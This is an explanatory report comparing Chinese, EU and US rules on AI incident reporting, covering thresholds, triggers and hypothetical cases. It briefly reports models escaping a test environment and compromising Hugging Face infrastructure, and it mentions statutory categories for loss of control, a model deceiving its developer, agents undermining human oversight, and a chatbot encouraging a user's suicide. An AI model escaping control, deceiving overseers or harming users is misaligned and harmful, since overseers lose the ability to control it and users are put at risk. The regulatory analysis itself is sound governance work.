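# AI incident reporting and emergency response: Chinese, EU and US requirements compared

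## The rules compared and their legal status

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after one of its AI systems has caused harm, leaked data or acted outside its instructions. China, the European Union and a few US states now have laws that require such reports, but the laws differ in which events must be reported, which companies must report them and how quickly. Aviation and workplace safety regulators have collected similar reports for decades, but the practice is new for AI, and much of what companies hear called a reporting "requirement" is still a draft, a technical standard or advice.

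The most immediate purpose of incident reporting is to contain harm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, issued its incident rules in 2025. One of its officials explained at the time that early notice lets the authorities deal with an incident in time and keep the harm from spreading, according to Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a question-and-answer text. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, adds accountability and public trust as purposes. Reporting also helps prevent future incidents, though this takes longer. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group on AI governance, described reporting as a feedback loop in which regulators and developers collect incidents, look for patterns and root causes, and change their practice before the same failure recurs.

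Accountability and learning can conflict, as two older American systems show. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets anyone send a confidential account of a near miss (an event that almost caused an accident) to NASA, a neutral third party, and aviation workers who report typically get limited immunity. Convergence Analysis credits that design with a drastic fall in the aviation fatality rate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, by contrast, follows up reports of unsafe work with investigations and heavy fines. The AI laws now in force are closer to the workplace model because they make reporting compulsory and allow penalties for companies that fail to report.

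The best-known public incident database, the AI Incident Database of the Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers cases that members of the public submit from news articles and other open sources. It follows no regulatory standard, and developers do not have to provide information or respond. Such a database therefore contains what journalists and users noticed, while a report to a regulator can include what only the company knows, such as its logs, its diagnosis of the cause, or a failure inside a laboratory that no outsider saw.

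### Where each jurisdiction put the duty

China treats an AI failure mainly as a network failure. The duty to report falls on every "network operator", which legally means anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, including AI services. A start-up with a chatbot and a hospital that runs diagnostic software on its own servers are both network operators. The duty depends on the damage to networks, data and the services that rely on them, whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty disk or a model.

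The EU started from product safety law, which requires the maker of a lift or a medical device to tell the authorities when the product injures someone. Its AI Act places the reporting duty on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its name. A provider has to report only if its product belongs to one of the Act's regulated classes, and the duty starts on different dates for different classes.

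In the United States, the states acted first, with laws that apply to a few large developers. California's statute covers companies that train the most capable models, regardless of the sector where the harm occurs. Other companies do not have to report under it, even if their products fail badly.

China, the EU and the US all have reporting duties in both general and AI-specific laws, but they differ in which they emphasize. A European company whose AI system leaks personal data also has to notify the data protection authority under the EU's general privacy law, and American states have their own data breach statutes. China's AI rules contain reporting articles too, though narrow ones. Still, the type of law each relies on most explains much of the remaining difference. Chinese law covers almost every company but only certain kinds of damage, while the American state laws deal specifically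 with AI and cover very few companies.

### Binding rules, standards and guidance

A binding rule comes from a legislature or a regulator with statutory powers, and the authorities can punish a breach. A standard is a technical document written by a committee of experts, which companies may ignore unless a law or contract refers to it. Voluntary guidance is advice from a public body on how to behave or how to read a rule.

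Voluntary documents can gain legal effect. China's national standard for grading cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023, is recommended and not binding by itself. However, the CAC modelled the annex of its incident rules on the standard, according to an official's remarks to reporters carried by Huanqiu, and operators must now use that annex to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Guidance can also gain legal weight, for instance when a court uses it to judge whether someone took reasonable care. A draft has no legal force in any of the three systems, whoever wrote it.

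| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Cybersecurity Law | 2017; amendment of October 2025 | Binding statute | Amended text in force since 1 January 2026 |
| National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures | Draft December 2023; final text 11 September 2025 | Binding regulation | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| Deep synthesis provisions, Article 10 | January 2023 | Binding regulation | In force; concerns illegal and "negative" content |
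| Interim measures on generative AI, Article 14 | August 2023 | Binding regulation | In force; concerns illegal content |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | April 2026 | Binding regulation | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| TC260 emergency response guide | September 2025 | Voluntary guide | Available for use |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary framework | Latest version |
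| Expert drafts of an AI law | From 2023 | None | Proposals by scholars |
| **European Union** | | | |
| AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general models) | Act of 2024 | Binding regulation | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Act of 2024 | Binding regulation | Original start 2 August 2026; practical effect in doubt until December 2027 |
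| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary; helps signatories show compliance | In use |
| Commission guidance on Article 73 | 26 September 2025 | Guidance | Draft; no final text apparent |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 8 July 2026 | Binding regulation | In force since late July 2026 |
| **United States** | | | |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding state statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
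| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Binding state statute | Start date 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 6 July 2026 | Binding state statute | Bears the governor's signature |
| Key practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Available for use |
| White House AI task force | October 2026 | No duty for companies | New body |
| Federal bills on AI incidents | From 2024 | None before passage | Congress has passed none |

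### China

China's reporting duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law. Article 25 of the version in force in 2025 required network operators to report events that endanger network security and left the details to other rules. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the law in October 2025. The new text contains the law's first explicit reference to AI, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The reference is a promise of state support for research, training data, computing infrastructure and safety oversight, with no mechanism to carry it out, so it adds no AI reporting duty.

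The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures set out the details. The CAC opened a consultation on a draft on 8 December 2023 and adopted the final text on 11 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*. According to Convergence Analysis's summary, the draft set a single one-hour reporting limit for every incident in the top three of four severity levels. But the final version, translated in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, has separate limits for different types of operator.

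Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) finds nothing substantively new in the Measures, because the primary duties come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. That is right in a strict legal sense, but a duty to report "according to regulations" is hard to break or enforce while the thresholds and time limits are scattered across several texts. According to Inside Privacy, the real advance is that the Measures collect them in a single framework. The blog also suggests that the Measures cover only incidents on networks inside China, so a breach on a foreign server might fall outside them even when the victims are Chinese. This reading matters a good deal for foreign AI companies with Chinese users, but it is still a law firm's interpretation.

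The Measures do not mention AI. They cover AI failures because their definition of an incident includes harm from human actions, vulnerabilities and software defects, and a model is software. The specialised AI rules contain little about incidents. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists seven instruments, one still a draft, as the basic framework of Chinese AI regulation, and the incident Measures are not among them.

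The specialised rules contain a duty to report unlawful content. Article 10 of the deep synthesis provisions, which govern AI-made text, voices, images and virtual persons, requires a service that discovers illegal or "negative" information to inform the authorities. Article 14 of the interim measures on generative AI similarly requires the provider to stop generating unlawful content, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the content. These articles serve both censorship and consumer protection, and unlike the cybersecurity rules, they have no severity threshold. As 解 and colleagues explain, the generative AI measures exclude companies that only do research or use a model internally without offering it to the public in China. Chinese law would require a company to report an accident during internal tests only if the accident qualified as a cybersecurity incident.

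The newest binding text covers AI companions, virtual partners and similar services that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Five agencies, including the CAC, issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office on several occasions, including when the service launches and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a user makes explicit threats of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These two duties resemble incident reporting but do not amount to it, because the assessment comes before any harm and, in an emergency, the provider contacts a private person.

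Non-binding guidance supplements China's binding rules. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC's direction and published a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document on AI risks and countermeasures, reached version 3.0 in September 2026. Neither document can support a penalty by itself, but ignoring guidance so closely tied to the CAC is riskier for a Chinese company than the term "non-binding" suggests.

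China has no general AI statute. Scholars have written several drafts since 2023, including a model law from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which indicate what experts would like a law to contain. On 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm newsletter that discloses the use of AI in its preparation. The statement, as reported, gave no date for the law, and the provisions in the scholars' drafts may not appear in an official bill.

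### European Union

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without national legislation. The Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU published the final text in July 2024. Its provisions take effect in stages over several years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Two articles of the Act contain the duty to report a "serious incident", its term for an AI incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm.

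Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities; act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the clause. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models already on the market. The AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported.

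The article appears to have begun to work. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case, though it may not in the next one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

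The Code of Practice for general-purpose models details the duties that Article 55 leaves vague. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. A company that signs the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while other companies must show by other means that they meet the same legal duty. The Commission has separately issued a template for reports under Article 55. Another code, in place since 2026, covers the transparency of AI-generated content, including labels and watermarks, and has more than 180 signatories.

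Article 73 concerns high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, AI components in robot-assisted surgery, and safety components in transport as examples. The rules for these systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that simplifies the Act and delays parts of it, has postponed them. The Parliament and the member states adopted the regulation in June, and it is dated 8 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July, nine days before the old start date, with entry into force three days after publication.

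According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028.

It is unclear whether the postponement also covers the duty to report. Article 73 is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, the supervision of products after sale, rather than among the high-risk requirements, so a lawyer could argue that its original date of 2 August 2026 still holds. The counter-argument is that Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so if the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have also moved to 2027, the duty currently applies to nobody. The second reading seems more natural, but it depends on the exact wording of the amended timetable in Article 113, and a provider of surgical software,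 for example, would be unwise to rely on it without legal advice.

The reporting duty that certainly applies today under the AI Act is the one in Article 55, which covers a small number of very capable models. An employer's screening tool or a bank's credit model probably falls under no AI-specific reporting duty before December 2027, though privacy and cybersecurity law may still require a notice.

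The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also provisional. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and asked for comments, in particular on the overlap with other reporting regimes. It then expected the duty to start in August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the pressure to finish has eased because the main deadline has moved back by more than a year.

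### United States

No US federal statute requires AI developers to report AI incidents as such. The binding rules come from three states. California's was the first, and its governor signed it, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires reports of "critical safety incidents".

SB 53 has a slightly different purpose from the Chinese and European rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as an answer to an evidence dilemma, in which a legislature may entrench bad policy by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, including incident reports, and gives public bodies the means to check it. Although the reporting duty has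 been law since January, the report says that California still has to decide how to sort incoming reports and needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

New York and Illinois followed the Californian model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its reporting requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Merits & Tree, drawing on the local outlet Capitol News Illinois, reports that the Illinois act adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such duty in the country, and a channel for developers to report risks to the state. The newsletter also puts the three states' combined share of the US AI market at about 40 per cent and infers that their laws amount to a de facto national standard. This is plausible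 for the largest developers, which are unlikely to keep separate incident procedures for different states.

Three US federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026: NIST, which sets standards, the NSA, which handles signals intelligence, and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the current federal term for advanced AI, but the document defines an agent as a generative model with software that equips it with tools, which fits products already on sale. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting, and the ninth is to notify the government. It centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. No binding rule in the three jurisdictions focuses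 so directly on such incidents, but a developer can disregard the guidance without breaking any law.

NIST is preparing more advice. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and listed an update of NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response among the institute's next tasks. The division of responsibility within the government is less clear. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported on 5 October that the cybersecurity agency CISA had no part in the administration's new AI task force. Eleven days later, CISA was named as a co-author of the guidance on AI incidents. The task force places no duty on companies.

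Convergence Analysis predicted in 2024 that China, the EU and the US would all have mandatory reporting of severe AI incidents within two to three years. In the US, this has come true only at the state level. Two 2024 bills, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in the Senate and the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in the House, would have had federal bodies track AI incidents, largely through voluntary reports. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

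## Which harms must be reported

A company must report an event that meets a legal test, called a trigger. Most triggers are based on harm that has already occurred, but the type of harm differs by jurisdiction. China's main rule covers damage to networks and data, the EU's covers harm to people, property and rights, and the US state laws cover bodily injury from a few named causes and very large-scale disasters. The same accident can therefore be an emergency of the highest grade in one jurisdiction and not reportable in another.

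### Damage to networks and data in China

According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), an event must meet three conditions to be a cybersecurity incident under the Measures of 2025. It must have a cause such as human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a software or hardware fault, or force majeure. It must harm a network, an information system, or the data and business applications inside it. It must also negatively affect the country, society and the economy.

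The definition covers almost any cause, but its condition about networks and data excludes many events. If a hospital's language model corrupts appointment records, this is a cybersecurity incident because it harms data and a business application. If the model instead gives a patient dangerous advice while every server runs normally, the event probably falls outside the definition, even if the patient dies. A lawyer could argue that a model that gives bad answers is itself a damaged application, but the annex to the Measures offers little support for this, since none of its figures is for deaths or injuries.

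An operator that learns of an incident must grade it using this annex. Morgan Lewis translates the four grades as particularly major, major, relatively large and general, and only the top three must be reported. CBL Translations and DLA Piper (2025) use "major" for the lowest reportable grade, which Morgan Lewis calls "relatively large", so the figures are a safer guide than the names when comparing summaries.

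| Measure of harm | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Critical infrastructure completely down | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure down | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
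| Official portal or key news site unreachable | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of the population with disrupted daily life | 30% of a municipal region | 50% of a municipal region | 50% of a province |
| Number of people with disrupted daily life | 100,000 | 10 million (probably an error) | 10 million |
| Illegal content on the home page of a hacked site | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
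| Illegal content on its other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Forwards of that content on social platforms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views or clicks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

An incident falls into a grade if it meets any one of that grade's thresholds. The thresholds are inclusive, so a leak that exposes exactly one million people is reportable. "Daily life" covers water, electricity, gas, heating, transport, medical care and shopping. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million people for both upper grades in the "daily life" row. The figure for the middle grade may be a translation error, since the figures in every other row rise or cover a larger region with each grade. One million would fit that pattern. The CAC relaxed at least one threshold between the December 2023 draft and the final text. In the draft, disruption to 30 per cent of a single province's population was enough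 for the top grade, but the final version requires 50 per cent.

Most AI companies don't run power grids or government portals, so the rows on personal information and economic loss matter most to them. A chatbot company whose software bug exposes the conversations of 1.2 million users has to report the leak. If the bug affected 900,000 users, the incident would normally stay in the general grade, but Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law separately requires companies to notify the authorities of leaks and sets no minimum number of users. The threshold for economic loss is 5 million yuan (roughly 700,000 US dollars), which a large online service could lose in an afternoon.

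The annex also makes some incidents reportable regardless of its numerical thresholds. A theft of "important data", the Data Security Law's category for data that could endanger national security or the public interest, must be reported if it poses a serious threat to national security and social stability. A final clause covers any other incident that poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. An operator whose incident falls just below every threshold therefore cannot be sure that it is exempt from reporting, because the authorities may later judge the threat to be more serious than the operator did.

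The rows on illegal content apply only when someone attacks and alters an official portal, a news site or an online platform, and illegal material spreads as a result. They do not cover a chatbot that writes the same material because a user asked for it, since nobody has tampered with a site.

### The Chinese guide for generative AI

TC260's guide of September 2025 is voluntary, but it deals much more directly with what can go wrong in a chatbot or an image generator. Summaries of it disagree on a basic point, the number of incident types. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, lists three:

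- content incidents, in which a service produces harmful or illegal information as existing Chinese AI standards define it;
- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the deliberate corruption of data ("poisoning");
- attacks, such as tampering with the model or flooding the service with traffic until it fails.

By contrast, MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) count ten categories. Both counts can be right. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide adopts the method in section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for grading cybersecurity incidents, and names content, data and attacks "among others".

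The ten categories come from that parent standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Guidelines for category and classification of cybersecurity incidents* (2023), which replaced a version with seven. Besides content, data and attacks, they include malicious programs, equipment failures, breaches of operating rules, latent hazards, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and a residual category. The guide evidently singles out the three that matter most for generative AI. A data-centre fire that takes a chatbot offline would still count as an equipment failure or force majeure.

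The guide grades incidents on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives examples for the top two levels. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security belongs in Level 1, the most severe, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs in Level 2. The 2024 draft was similar. Under it, a manipulated model or harmful output that disrupts public safety could reach the top level (Werner, 2024, *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*).

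The guide differs from the Measures most in its treatment of social harm. Under the guide, false text can be a Level 1 incident even if no server fails, whereas the Measures apply when a network or its data is damaged. The guide also covers less severe incidents. It provides for immediate reports at Level 3 and above and routine reports below that (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, 2025), while the Measures require no report of a general incident. A provider that omits the routine reports does not breach the Measures, but the privacy law may still require it to report a small leak, and the rules on illegal content may require it to report a single output.

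### Illegal content

Article 14 of the interim measures on generative AI is binding and requires providers to report unlawful content they discover. It sets no severity grades, so even a single unlawful output must be reported. Providers must also warn, restrict or cut off anyone they find using their service for illegal activity, keep the records and inform the authorities. Article 11 of the deep synthesis provisions also requires providers to take steps to refute false information, keep records and report it to the CAC and other competent departments.

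Unlawful content is a broad category under Article 4 of the interim measures, which prohibits incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information that other laws forbid. GB/T 45654, a recommended national standard from 2025, helps providers test for such output before and after launch. Zhang and colleagues count 31 risk categories in it, ranging from content safety and discrimination to commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. An output that falls into one of these categories is not necessarily illegal, but a provider that screens for all 31 will find much that it may have to report.

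After a failure, a Chinese provider therefore has to measure the damage to systems and data against the annex, and separately decide whether any output broke the law, however few people saw it.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act has one definition for both of the Act's reporting duties. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four harms:

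- (a) someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious damage to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss, and one death is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret each part of the definition for high-risk systems. The draft expressly excludes Article 55, which covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, so those providers can consult its reasoning but cannot rely on it. Their main guidance is the Code of Practice, which treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, as Zhang and colleagues note.

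The Act does not define "incident", and the draft defines "malfunction" broadly. A system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance the provider promised in its technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications, a marked drop in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Such failures are very common, so whether one must be reported depends almost entirely on the harm and its link to the failure.

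The Commission proposes a counterfactual test for that link. A failure is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not or probably would not have occurred without it. The cause can also be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. Including indirect causes matters because many AI products only advise a person who then decides. If the law counted only direct harm, providers could always blame the doctor, the loan officer or the recruiter.

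The draft counts harm only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen, which excludes harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use. Providers and regulators will probably argue most about which uses were foreseeable, because people use general chatbots for nearly everything.

The Commission borrowed its examples for limb (a) from guidance on medical devices. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness or injury, lasting or temporary impairment of a bodily function, medical treatment or surgery to prevent either of these, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and a serious psychological disease that keeps a person from significant activities of daily life. For AI medical devices, however, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already has a reporting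 system for injuries. The provider of the image-reading software in the Commission's example would therefore normally report the patient's injury under medical device law.

Limb (b) is hard to satisfy because it covers only irreversible disruption. The draft's examples are damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, permanent loss of patient or civil records, and the loss of a satellite. Suppose an AI error shuts down a regional power grid for seven hours and engineers then restore it completely. In China, the incident belongs in the highest grade if the state has designated the grid as critical infrastructure. In the EU, limb (b) does not apply because the disruption was reversed. The grid company would probably still have to notify the authorities under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers severe disruption whether or not it can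 be reversed.

Limb (c) is the most contested because it is the only one without the word "serious". Read literally, it would make every breach of a law protecting rights reportable. The Commission proposes to count only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Otherwise, it argues, reports that require no action would overwhelm the authorities. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

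The draft is inconsistent on this point. Its discussion of causation also gives the example of one person who is refused a loan because a system wrongly marked them as unreliable, which is not a large-scale infringement. Another respectable argument against the narrow reading is that the legislature put "serious" in three of the definition's four parts but left it out of the one on infringements, and guidance cannot amend a regulation. In favour of the narrow reading, the term being defined is "serious incident", and the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, with which the Commission wants to align the Act, also requires a serious violation of human rights. The narrow reading is more workable, but a provider that relies on it not to report an incident takes a risk until a court confirms it or the Commission adopts a final text.

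Under limb (d), damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The draft says the cost should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, but does not treat it as decisive. Cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods also count. For environmental damage, the draft refers to existing EU directives, where the criteria are how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed, naturally or by people.

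### Deaths and dollars in the American state laws

California's SB 53 counts three kinds of harm as critical safety incidents. Two of them cover any death or bodily injury that has a specified cause. In the first, an outsider has gained unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training), altered them or copied them. In the second, the developer has lost control of the model. A single injury is enough, and it need not be serious. The statute also covers one type of event without any injury, in which a model deceives its own developer.

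The remaining kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The model must have contributed materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In addition, the incident must involve one of three types of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
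- evasion of the control of the developer or user.

The law also exempts risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

These conditions leave a wide gap between one injury and a catastrophe. Suppose a model in normal commercial use helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 20 people. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not require a report of those deaths, because nobody stole the weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, and the toll is below the threshold. The threshold for property damage is also high, at more than a thousand times the loss at which China's Measures begin to apply. Zhang and colleagues find the Californian figures consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disaster relief. That plan is a better comparison than the cybersecurity grades, because SB 53 deals with disasters.

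New York's RAISE Act differs little from SB 53 in which harms must be reported. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to SB 53's, with some stronger provisions on other matters, such as higher penalties for repeat violations. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a separate threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state adopted California's model before the law took effect. A developer whose procedures follow SB 53 should therefore need to make few changes to its list of reportable harms.

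The Illinois act follows the same model. Its audit and its channel for risk reports concern how the state learns about and checks a developer's conduct, not the death and dollar thresholds for reporting an event. The definitions may still differ, so a developer should compare the wording before assuming that the Californian figures apply in Illinois.

### Three hypothetical events

If a chatbot spends weeks encouraging a depressed user to commit suicide and the user does so, the EU's definition fits the case best. A death falls under limb (a), and the counterfactual test does not require the conversations to be the only cause, so the user's illness does not by itself exclude the case. Whether there is a duty to report still depends on the product. If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable general models, Article 55 requires the model's provider to report. If a small company built a companion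 app on a weaker model, there may be no duty under the AI Act even after December 2027, because chatbots as such are not a high-risk class.

In China, the Measures probably do not apply, because no network or data was harmed, but the content rules probably do. GB/T 45654 lists damage to other people's physical and mental health among its risks, and a provider that found the conversations would have good reason to treat them as unlawful output under Article 14. The provider would then be reporting what the chatbot wrote rather than the death, and would have had the same duty if the user had survived.

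SB 53 does not require a report of a single death linked to a persuasive chatbot in ordinary service. One death is too few for the law's provision on catastrophic harm, and its provisions on injury require stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control. From July 2027, another California law, on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will not learn from these totals what happened to any one person.

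In the second event, someone uses a video generator to fake the collapse of a dam, two million people watch the clip, and thousands leave their homes. Under China's Measures, views count only when the content spreads through a site that an attacker has altered, so this clip's views don't count, even though they are double the figure for the highest grade. Under the deep synthesis provisions, however, a provider that discovers someone used its generator to make false information must help refute the rumour and report it. The voluntary guide would rank such a rumour high on its scale because of the harm to society.

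No limb of the EU definition covers false content as such. If people die in a crush on the road out of town, the clip has indirectly led to deaths and limb (a) may apply, at least where a model under Article 55 produced it. The provider could still object that there was no "incident or malfunction" because its generator did what the user asked. This defence would probably be weak, since the Commission's draft counts foreseeable misuse. In California the rumour is not reportable even if the panic costs $2 billion, because spreading a false story at a person's request is not among the conduct SB 53 lists.

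The third event involves a large employer whose screening software has ranked women below equally qualified men for a year. This is nearly identical to the Commission's example for limb (c). Recruitment software counts as high-risk, the harm is on a large scale, and the employer's final say does not break the chain of causation. The case would therefore be reportable in the EU, though in practice probably only from December 2027, when the rules for such systems are due to start.

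China's reporting triggers largely don't cover hiring software that ranks women lower. The software has caused no leak or interruption, and the interim measures cover generative services for the public, not an employer's internal ranking tool. According to Werner, the draft of TC260's guide did include biased or discriminatory content among its case studies. That would help if a public chatbot produced insulting text about women, but a low score in a hiring database isn't published content. The American frontier laws don't cover this case either. Discrimination in hiring is illegal in the United States, but rejected applicants mostly have to discover it and complain themselves, which is difficult when they never see how the software ranked anyone else.

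### Whether harmful content should count as an incident

The chatbot and the rumour both caused harm through words and images, without any technical failure. Such cases are the best argument for China's decision to treat content as a category of incident. Generative models produce content, so a reporting system that covers only broken servers and stolen data will miss many of the ways these models can hurt people. The Chinese guidance includes non-political examples that a regulator in any country would want to know about. According to AI Safety in China, the guide counts a model that shares hacking techniques as a content incident, and Werner describes a case in the draft in which a system produced misleading medical information.

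A content trigger would also allow earlier reporting. The EU's definition requires an injury or another listed harm, so false medical advice becomes reportable only after someone has followed it and been harmed. If providers had to report dangerous advice when they found it, they could warn the authorities in time to protect other users.

Critics object that Chinese law defines harmful content to suit the state. The parent standard's content category has eight subtypes, and "reactionary propaganda" (a rough translation) is listed first, ahead of terrorism, pornography, false information and fraud. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft of the national safety standard for generative AI as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. In its introduction, CSET acknowledges that the draft addresses some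 cybersecurity concerns but concludes that it mainly targets output the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Trivium China's headline, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), likewise presents TC260's emergency guide as a means of controlling content, although the article recognises that the guide covers other risks too.

The objection is strongest against Article 14, which requires a company that finds someone using its chatbot for illegal activity to keep the records and inform the authorities. Where the law treats some political speech as illegal, this duty can expose dissidents as well as fraudsters. The lack of a severity threshold makes this worse, since one conversation is enough to require a report. Notices about forbidden opinions also make safety problems harder to spot, because the regulator has to find notices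 about dangerous medical advice among them.

Incident reporting could still cover some content, but illegality is the wrong test, because a duty to report illegal content covers whatever a government chooses to prohibit. A trigger could instead name specific dangers, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement of suicide, and require evidence that the output had reached someone who might act on it. Such a rule would make the chatbot case reportable before the death and would not cover political opinions. The dam rumour is harder to handle, because a provider has to judge what is true before reporting the rumour as false, and a government that receives such reports gains a say in that judgement. A requirement of likely physical harm would cover a fake evacuation order and exclude most political falsehoods, though officials could still interpret "likely" too broadly.

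## Loss of control and near misses

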